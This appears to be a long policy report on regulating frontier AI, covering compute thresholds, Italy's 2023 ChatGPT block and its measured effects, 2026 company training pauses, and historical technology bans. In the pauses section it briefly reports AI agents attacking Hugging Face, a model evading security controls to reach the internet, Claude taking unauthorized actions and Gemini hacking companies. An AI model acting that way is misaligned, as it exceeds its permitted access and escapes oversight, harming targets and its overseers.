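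Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU's threshold, and then lets it work on each question for hours. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that such a model could become as powerful as those above the threshold, though a model at GPT-4's level might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more inference. A threshold that counted inference would depend on how each customer used the model, which a regulator would find much harder to check than a single training run.

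*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the AI researcher Sara Hooker's conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as one tool among many, useful for deciding which models a regulator should examine more closely. Their defence works well for the AI Act, because the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. It works less well for a pause like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, because a developer below the threshold could keep training.

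### Raising or lowering the number

Lawmakers could update the threshold regularly, as the Sanders-Casar bill would every year, but people who favour updating disagree about whether to raise or lower it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that thresholds will rise over time so that they affect only a few frontier systems. Fixed thresholds cover more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶. If the EU's evaluation unit still had 36 people, the 165 models would amount to four or five per person.

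*The Closing Window* argues instead that the compute threshold must come down if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it.

The arguments for raising and for lowering the compute threshold can both be right, because a threshold can serve different purposes. A regulator that wants to watch the leading companies should raise it as training runs grow. One that wants to stop anybody from building a model with a particular dangerous ability should lower it as methods improve, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

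A threshold adjusted once a year also becomes outdated between adjustments. If compute needs fall threefold a year, a threshold that is right on 1 January is three times too high by 31 December. A company could legally train a model in the autumn that the regulator would block after the January adjustment. The regulator could cover the whole year by setting the threshold at a third of the right level in January, but it would then restrict many harmless models in the spring. It would also need to know how fast methods were improving. If it assumed a threefold fall and the true figure was sixtyfold, even the lowered threshold would be 20 times too high by the end of the year.

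*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which supports a pause based on a compute threshold, suggests adjusting the threshold based on capability tests. But a regulator might then discover that the threshold was too high only after a model below it had shown a dangerous ability. Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute" promising, a measure that counts a training run as larger if it uses more efficient methods. A run of 10²⁴ operations with methods nine times as efficient as the old ones would count as 9 × 10²⁴. A threshold in effective compute would go out of date more slowly, but companies could dispute whether their methods were nine times as efficient or only four.

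Lowering the threshold may eventually stop working. If someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip, no government could monitor every computer capable of it.

### Two opposite conclusions

Some opponents of regulation argue that detailed statutes are futile because Congress or the EU will always be regulating last year's product. They would rely on existing law and voluntary standards instead. Amodei used a milder version of this argument to explain why he at first supported only transparency laws. Supporters of a ban also doubt that detailed rules will arrive in time, but they want legislators to pass a simple prohibition or pause.

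The AI Act suggests that statutes take years, but it is poor evidence that they are futile. Legislators rewrote it halfway through, after a new kind of model surprised them, and the Commission can now enforce rules on such models.

Voluntary standards aren't reliably faster than law. The EU had to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems largely because the standards were late. But the Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply, was ready within a year of the Act entering into force, even though nearly a thousand participants helped draft it. Even a voluntary code that keeps up with the technology can fail to bind the company that most needs it. More than 20 companies signed the Code, but Meta declined, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

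A ban is easier to explain than the AI Act, but it also has to pass a legislature. Its definitions can go out of date too, and the compute threshold for the Sanders-Casar pause would do so as quickly as the EU's.

A ban has one advantage over detailed rules, which is that it is safer when lawmakers are slow to act. Dangerous work may continue under an outdated rule until somebody updates it, whereas an outdated ban keeps the work stopped until companies that want to resume persuade legislators to change the law. This makes a ban a sensible way to treat a harm that nobody could reverse.

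It also means that a mistaken ban could last for decades. Patients whom a banned system would have cured can't campaign to lift the ban, because they don't know that the system would have cured them. Collingridge wanted people to learn about a technology through small, reversible steps, and a ban imposed early, while it is still easy to impose, would prevent some of that learning.

### Laws that can change faster

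A legislature can set a law's aim and let an agency update the details. The EU has done this with the compute threshold, which the Commission must amend when technical progress makes it necessary. The Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. If compute needs fall threefold a year, they fall only 1.7-fold in six months, so the procedure is probably fast enough. But an agency might not use its power. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text of the law, shows that the threshold was still 10²⁵ on 27 July 2026, more than two and a half years after negotiators agreed on the Act.

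American agencies have less freedom. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so Congress would have to grant the power explicitly. Delegation also takes decisions away from elected legislators. Ojha points out in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that democratic institutions are slow because they are meant to deliberate and limit power.

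An expiry date forces legislators to review a law, which is useful if they don't know how the technology will develop, but it doesn't guarantee that they will review it carefully. Congress set an end date of 2005 for 16 of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A fixed end date also weakens a pause on AI, because companies can buy chips and prepare their next training run while they wait for the pause to end.

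Liability law doesn't need updating, because it requires companies to take reasonable care and lets courts decide what that means. In 1928, two American tugs lost coal barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. No law required tugs to carry radios, and most owners didn't supply them, but an appeals court held the tugs liable. A court could similarly find that an AI company should have used a safeguard that was available but not yet common. But the tug decision came four years after the storm, which is longer than the time since GPT-4's release.

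Emergency orders, such as the suspensions that the FRONTIER Act would allow, are much quicker. But an order can only follow a warning, and OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents had done. Officials also have to decide which warnings to believe. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to block its launch in case it destroyed the Earth. The court refused an emergency order, and a spokesperson said that a full decision could take several years. The refusal was right, but a court would have as little time to judge a true warning about AI.

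Legislators themselves can also move fast. The Commission proposed its amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, and they came into force about eight months later. Besides postponing the high-risk duties, they ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X in January 2026 after such images, made with its chatbot Grok, appeared there. The ban took effect on 2 December, less than a year after the investigation opened.

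That ban was unusually easy to pass because it was narrow, the harm was visible, and few people wanted to defend the product. Legislators also had a deadline, because high-risk duties would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August. A ban on superintelligence would be broader and address a harm nobody has seen. MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* warns of another danger, that politicians will want to rewrite AI law whenever a new product attracts enough hype.

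The ban on sexual images also came too late for the people already depicted in them, though it can still protect others. If the harm were irreversible, legislators would have to act while experts were still debating whether it was real.

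## What happened when generative AI was banned or paused

A regulator enforcing an existing law can act much faster than a legislature writing a new one. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order made ChatGPT unavailable there for about a month, which gave economists a rare chance to measure what people lost without it.

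### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The authority, known as the Garante, acted ten days after a leak at OpenAI. The leak affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to the press release reprinted in VareseNews (2023). The Garante's president issued the order alone under an emergency procedure, and the other members approved it on 8 April.

Besides the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data. The Garante also saw no legal basis for collecting and storing so much personal data to train a model. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, repeats the further objections that ChatGPT gave out false information about people and that it had no age check, although OpenAI offered it only to people over 13.

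The order restricted data processing and did not explicitly ban chatbots. But ChatGPT can't answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. In practice, this was a temporary ban on one company's chatbot.

OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later the Garante offered to suspend the order if the company met seven conditions, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out. OpenAI had to:

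- publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data
- show that notice to Italian users before they signed up or logged back in
- let anyone in Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data
- correct false information about a person, or delete the data if correction was technically impossible
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead
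- let users opt out of that training
- ask Italian users for their age

OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and added a form that let people in the EU opt out of having their data used for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that none of the changes regulators obtained would have happened voluntarily. That is hard to prove, but OpenAI had sold subscriptions for two months without making these changes and then made them within four weeks of losing a national market.

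The changes were also modest. A ten-year-old could get past the age gate by entering a false date of birth. OpenAI didn't have to delete its training data or retrain the model, so the Garante's most serious charge, that the mass collection of data had no legal basis, was still unresolved when the service came back.

### The fine and its annulment

The Garante pursued that charge in an ordinary investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024. It found that the company had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had not given users enough information, had no age checks and had failed to report the leak to the Garante.

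The Garante also accused OpenAI of never running the information campaign it had ordered in April 2023. OpenAI had regained its Italian users by meeting the first seven demands, so the Garante had much less leverage over the remaining two. Along with the fine, the Garante ordered a new six-month campaign.

OpenAI appealed to Rome's court of first instance, the Tribunale di Roma (2026). The court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the decision a year later. The central issue was the "one-stop shop", a GDPR rule under which a company with an office in the EU deals mainly with the authority in that office's country. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act in its own territory. But on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante began penalty proceedings, the Irish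 authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and that it had passed the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge disagreed because European guidance required an authority to transfer any case it had not yet decided. The guidance said the problem arose "mainly" with continuing violations, but the judge pointed out that this wording didn't exclude completed ones.

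In *Establish, Then Escape?*, legal scholars Christakis and Monga (2026) find this reasoning unpersuasive and warn of an enforcement gap, in which a company could launch a product unlawfully and then open an Irish office before the investigators finished. The Irish authority could still take up the case, but as of March 2026 no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

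The court decided only that the wrong authority had imposed the fine. As PPC Land stresses, it never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the law, so the judgment did not clear the company. The emergency order led OpenAI to change the product in four weeks, while the ordinary procedure took three years and produced no penalty. This is an argument for temporary blocks, although a regulator that can take a product off the market before proving its case can also do so by mistake.

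### What the block did to programmers and firms

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, used the order as a natural experiment. They studied GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records the time of every public change. They compared the change in programmers' output in Italy with the change in countries that had no ban. If output fell from 10 to 8 in Italy while it rose from 10 to 11 in the other countries, this method would attribute a fall of 3 to the ban.

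Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published their first paper on the block, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, while ChatGPT was still unavailable in Italy. They compared 1,786 programmers in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. The chance that an Italian programmer published a release (a finished version of some software) fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the block, then returned to normal.

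The 50% figure applies only to programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, about 960 of the Italians. About 2.4% of such programmers published a release on a normal day, so the ban meant roughly 12 fewer people doing so each day. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for programmers who listed no organisation.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaces the first paper and reaches a very different conclusion. It followed more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared the four working days before Easter week with the first four working days of the ban. It found no significant effect on overall output, though Italian programmers closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks).

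| Group | Output | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| All programmers | No significant change | Closed about a third fewer issues |
| Less experienced (account opened in 2017 or later) | About 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, then a shrinking effect | Project owners accepted more of their changes |
| Experienced (account opened before 2017) | No significant change | Some sign that they closed fewer issues |

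So beginners seem to have worked slightly better without ChatGPT, possibly because it often gave them wrong answers. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. An experienced programmer would be more likely to spot a bad answer. ChatGPT may instead have distracted beginners, and the data don't show which explanation is right. Account age is also a crude measure of experience, since a veteran programmer may have joined GitHub only in 2018.

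People also tried to get around the block. The easiest way was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, the share of Italian Google searches concerning VPNs was 52 percentage points higher, on Google's scale, than Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated it would have been without the ban. It averaged 21 points higher over the week. Searching for a VPN doesn't prove someone used one, but use of hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, also rose by about 9%. Because some programmers evaded the ban, the effects of losing ChatGPT completely may have been larger than those Kreitmeir and Raschky measured.

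Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues (2023) found that during Italy's ban, shares in Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI returned about 9% less than shares in less exposed ones. Lost work can't explain a gap that large, because a company worth 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it lost a whole month's profit. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter regulation, or other news may have affected the same companies that month.

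All these studies concern an early version of ChatGPT that few companies had built into their work. Programmers in Italy could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology. A similar block in 2026 would probably be more disruptive, since companies now give AI agents whole tasks. The studies didn't measure the value of better privacy, so they can't show whether the ban did more good than harm. They also aren't evidence about the effects of a pause on training, because OpenAI could keep developing its models during the ban.

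### DeepSeek, Grok and the use of Europeans' posts

The Garante used the same power against DeepSeek in January 2025, after people in Italy and elsewhere had downloaded the Chinese chatbot millions of times within days. It ordered the two companies behind the chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data (Garante Privacy, 2026). OpenAI had offered within days to cooperate, but DeepSeek's operators told the Garante that European law didn't apply to them. The ban on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum.

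A national block is a weak measure against DeepSeek's models. They are open-weight, so an Italian company can run its own copy without sending any data to China. Running a copy this way protects users' privacy from DeepSeek, which was the purpose of the order, but a block would not contain a model that was dangerous in itself.

Other governments have blocked a chatbot and then let it return. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the same kind of sexual images that led the EU to investigate X. Both restored access within weeks, after the company promised safeguards.

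Ireland's data protection authority has stopped companies from training AI on certain data, but it has not blocked any product. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices, easier ways to object and filters on the model's output. In August 2024 the authority asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both companies could still train on other data, so these actions protected people's posts without slowing AI development much.

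### School bans

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, mainly over worries about cheating and wrong answers, though individual schools could ask for access. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, lifted the block. He said it had come from a "knee-jerk fear" that overlooked how the technology could help pupils and teachers.

The block could hardly have stopped cheating, since a pupil could use ChatGPT on a phone or at home. It probably had more effect on pupils without their own computer. But the reversal doesn't show that keeping chatbots out of lessons is a mistake. A school can still ban phones during a test, for example, which is easier to enforce because a teacher is in the room.

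### Europe's bans on particular uses

The bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act have applied since February 2025. They cover social scoring, software that manipulates people into harming themselves, systems used to infer workers' or pupils' emotions (except for medical or safety reasons), and databases of faces scraped indiscriminately from the web. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

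There is little public evidence of enforcement, partly because many countries were late to appoint enforcement authorities. Few fines could mean that companies stopped the banned practices, or that regulators weren't looking for them. Some of the bans also overlap with older law, so it is hard to tell how much Article 5 has added. For example, Italy had already fined Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition built on scraped photographs, €20 million under the GDPR in 2022.

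The EU's ban on AI systems that make such sexual images has applied only since 2 December 2026, so it has no enforcement record yet. An earlier case suggests that it will be difficult to enforce against anonymous operators abroad, who can ignore a fine and reopen under a new name. In October 2025 the Garante used privacy law to block Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude pictures, whose operator was registered in the British Virgin Islands. X is easier to police because it has European offices and advertisers, and its users know who runs it.

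### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

None of these government actions stopped a company from training a more capable model. In 2026 some companies voluntarily stopped such training themselves, although the year began with a move away from such restraint.

Anthropic had promised in its earlier safety policy to stop training if a model crossed a set capability threshold and the company couldn't be certain it would be safe. Semafor reported that the company replaced this promise with more flexible commitments in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This worry is reasonable, but the pledge was meant for that situation, since a company has the most reason to keep training when its rivals are close.

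### The pauses of August and September

The next pauses followed accidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It kept selling its existing products and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

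Anthropic also paused some of its work on unreleased models. It stopped outside cybersecurity tests, briefly stopped its own, and suspended riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the training had resumed by the time the company disclosed the pause.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. In September an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, and halted any use of them with tools such as a web browser. It later said that the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on 28 September OpenAI also stopped the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra,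 because its researchers had safety concerns.

OpenAI set no end date, promising to resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Diario TI reported that by the end of November OpenAI had classified a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as having a high capacity for self-improvement. This suggests at least some of the work had restarted, but it doesn't show when, or why OpenAI thought restarting was safe.

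Both companies asked METR to review the summer's incidents. Such a review can establish what the agents did, but it doesn't confirm that a company's chips were idle afterwards. Companies also don't always volunteer bad news. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to KTVU.

After the summer pauses, a commentator called Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's next pause was proactive.

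### Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait

Anthropic has moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the long first stage of training, from November to January. CEO Dario Amodei says no safety incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if safety and security still aren't good enough by then. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to add more than 100 others.

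The second measure is a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable, but it can still use it for safety research.

Both delays are short given how fast the industry moves. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in 14 days and 27% in six weeks. Amodei concedes that the delay is short, since American laboratories are often only a few months apart, and much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

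The delays are also short enough for companies to absorb. Anthropic's shares were up about 10% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public. Other news may explain the rise, but investors evidently didn't panic. A year's delay would test companies and their investors much more.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
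| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for release and the largest planned run | Sale of existing models | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | METR reviewed the July attack, which is different from checking the pause |
| Anthropic, summer | Cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Less risky training | Several weeks for the training | METR was to review the incidents |
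| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Work on less capable models | No end date given | Little, beyond OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of the next model | Sale of existing models and safety work | At least six weeks | Evaluators inside the company could look for signs of training |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to improve its successors | Safety research with that model | Two weeks after each such model | Evaluators would need to see what staff use the model for |

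Outsiders have a better chance of checking Anthropic's latest measures than they had of checking the summer pauses, because the company agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. But when METR reported in November that AI assistance had helped nearly double the pace of Anthropic's progress, the company withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI. Someone working in the building would also find it much harder to catch a researcher asking the new model for help with its successor on day ten than to notice a large training run.

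Amodei hopes that competitors will copy such measures. He argues that talented people prefer careful companies, so rivals adopt good practices to recruit them. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators after Anthropic had done so. But admitting a few evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping training while a rival continues. Amodei presents the delay and the wait as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them as it dropped its earlier pledge. Anthropic presumably also decides for itself which models advance the frontier and must wait.

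## What earlier bans on technologies achieved

In 1974 researchers around the world paused certain experiments after a group of American biologists asked them to. Results varied widely across that moratorium and four other attempts at restraint, which covered human cloning and gene editing, biological weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals, and nuclear weapons.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to put it into bacteria, and some worried that an altered bacterium could escape and make people ill. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking for a halt to certain experiments until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". Time's *Doomsday*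 reports that the proposed halt covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

The recombinant DNA moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected the laboratories, but few groups could do the experiments, most of them knew one another, and a scientist who ignored the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results.

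The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Scher and colleagues note that the most dangerous ones, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, were still forbidden. The US National Institutes of Health issued official guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke them. In 1977 a team in San Francisco working on the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before the agency had certified it as safe, and later destroyed the results.

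*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Berg's 2008 statement that 33 years of recombinant DNA experiments had produced no reported incident. The experiments may have been safe even without the moratorium. But the pause clearly didn't ruin the field, since bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978 and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982.

The biologists' moratorium is the best precedent for a pause that ends when a condition is met. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. But the biologists had much less to lose than an AI company. Although Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method during the moratorium, nobody was yet selling a product made with it.

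### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting child can pass on. No worldwide treaty forbids heritable gene editing or human cloning. In 2005 the UN General Assembly called on countries to prohibit human cloning, but the declaration isn't binding, and most restrictions are national. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and that no country explicitly allowed it.

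Enforcement depends largely on clinics, ethics committees and colleagues reporting what they see. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known about his plans but not alerted the public. A third edited child was born in 2019. China's guidelines forbade the experiment but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged He with practising medicine illegally. A court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo.

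Restrictions on human cloning and heritable gene editing have a good record, with no confirmed clone and three known edited children, but they have not had to withstand strong demand. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks that bans on cloning succeeded simply because very few people wanted clones. Most parents who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead of edited. Demand for editing could grow if it became safe and prevented common diseases. By late 2025 Preventive, a company in San Francisco, had raised $30 million to research heritable editing.

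### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Nearly 190 countries have joined. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and considered germs unreliable as weapons.

The convention has no inspectors. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) points out that a country can complain to the UN Security Council if it suspects another of cheating, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

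Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work in civilian institutes that supposedly made vaccines and pesticides, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Soviet scientists had also used recombinant DNA to make germs resist antibiotics, one of the kinds of experiment that Berg's group had asked everyone to stop.

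Scharre and Lamberth still rate the convention as generally successful, with some exceptions. Few countries are known to have built biological arsenals since 1972, but nobody can be sure, because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, partly because it feared that inspections would expose companies' secrets. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the underlying problem that the openness needed to prove compliance can also reveal weaknesses to an enemy.

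### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-flammable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Governments later tightened it to a full phase-out, and it now covers nearly 100 chemicals, according to UN News (2023). Every country has ratified it. Poorer countries got later deadlines and money to replace their equipment.

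Governments report their production and trade of the chemicals every year, and scientists independently measure the amounts in the air. In 2018 scientists discovered that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A later study traced 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using CFC-11 to make foam. Emissions fell again after China acted against the factories.

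WMO's *Ozone layer recovery is on track, helping avoid global warming by 0.5°C* reports that countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned ozone-depleting substances, and that the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by around 2066.

CFCs were valuable, but their makers could switch to selling substitutes. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, dropped most of its research on substitutes around 1980 and revived it in 1986, when international rules looked likely. The threat of a ban therefore helped create the substitutes that made it affordable. According to Euronews (2023), some of these substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases that would have added 0.3 to 0.5°C to global warming by 2100, so countries agreed in 2016 to cut them too.

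Governments also acted before the evidence was complete. Chemists had predicted in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol two weeks before scientists announced measurements firmly linking the hole to CFCs.

### Nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was running. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux's conclusion that rivals won't consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage.

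Later treaties had more modest aims. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and each country could detect the others' explosions from a distance. The three countries continued testing underground. France and China, which hadn't signed, kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

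Most countries have stopped testing nuclear weapons anyway. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996. Between 1998 and 2017, India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out about ten, and no other country carried out any. A worldwide network of seismic and other sensors makes a sizeable explosion very hard to hide.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids other members to acquire them. In exchange, these members get access to civilian nuclear power, and the five promise to negotiate disarmament. Inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that no material is missing. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued weapons secretly while they were members, and North Korea later withdrew. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

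According to Scharre and Lamberth, many people around 1970 expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades, but only nine have them today. This is partly because the United States promised to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany, which gave them an alternative to building their own bombs.

### The conditions for a successful ban

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that arms control works best when countries can do without a weapon, know exactly what is forbidden, can see whether others comply, and need the cooperation of only a few others. Sandberg adds that bans work better when the technology needs large, visible and expensive infrastructure. The table below gives a rough judgement of how far each case met five conditions when the restrictions began. It lists nuclear tests separately from the spread of nuclear weapons because tests are much easier to detect.

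| Case | Few producers | Visible activity | Available substitutes | Weak commercial or military value | Agreed evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Partly, through publication | Yes, safer experiments | Yes, at the time | No, only agreement that the risk was unknown |
| Human cloning and gene editing | No, many clinics could try | Partly | Usually, embryo screening | Yes, so far | Mostly |
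| Biological weapons | No | No | Yes, for nuclear powers | Disputed | Yes |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, in the air | Partly, then yes | No | Mostly |
| Nuclear tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, underground tests and later simulation | No | Yes, for fallout |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly | Yes, for protected allies | No | Yes |
| Frontier AI training | Yes | Partly, through large data centres | Partly, existing and narrower models | No | No |
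| Ordinary generative AI use | No | No | Partly, other software and human help | No | For some harms |

No single condition was essential. The CFC ban succeeded even though the product was valuable, and biologists paused their experiments without any evidence that the work had hurt anyone. But it seems to matter a lot whether violations are easy to detect. The Soviet Union hid an enormous weapons programme for nearly two decades under a treaty that had no inspectors. Scientists detected violations of the CFC ban within a few years by measuring the air.

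Frontier training most closely resembles the spread of nuclear weapons. It has few producers, needs expensive equipment that is hard to conceal completely, and could greatly benefit a country that cheats. The biggest difference is the evidence of harm. Everybody had seen what happened to Hiroshima, but BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may not do such visible harm before governments have to decide. The July attack on Hugging Face alarmed legislators, but it didn't settle whether AI could kill everyone.

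The NPT would also be an inadequate model for preventing extinction. Having nine nuclear-armed countries is far better than having 30, and a few thousand tonnes of illegal CFCs delay the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. But if one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a ban that stopped all but one developer would fail. Sandberg found that none of the bans he examined was watertight.

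Supporters of a ban can reply that superintelligence doesn't exist yet. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can stop other countries from copying an existing invention. It points out that innovation needs capital, educated people and the prospect of profit, which countries that defy international rules often struggle to attract. This supports acting early, but it is less reassuring about China, which already has companies close to the frontier.

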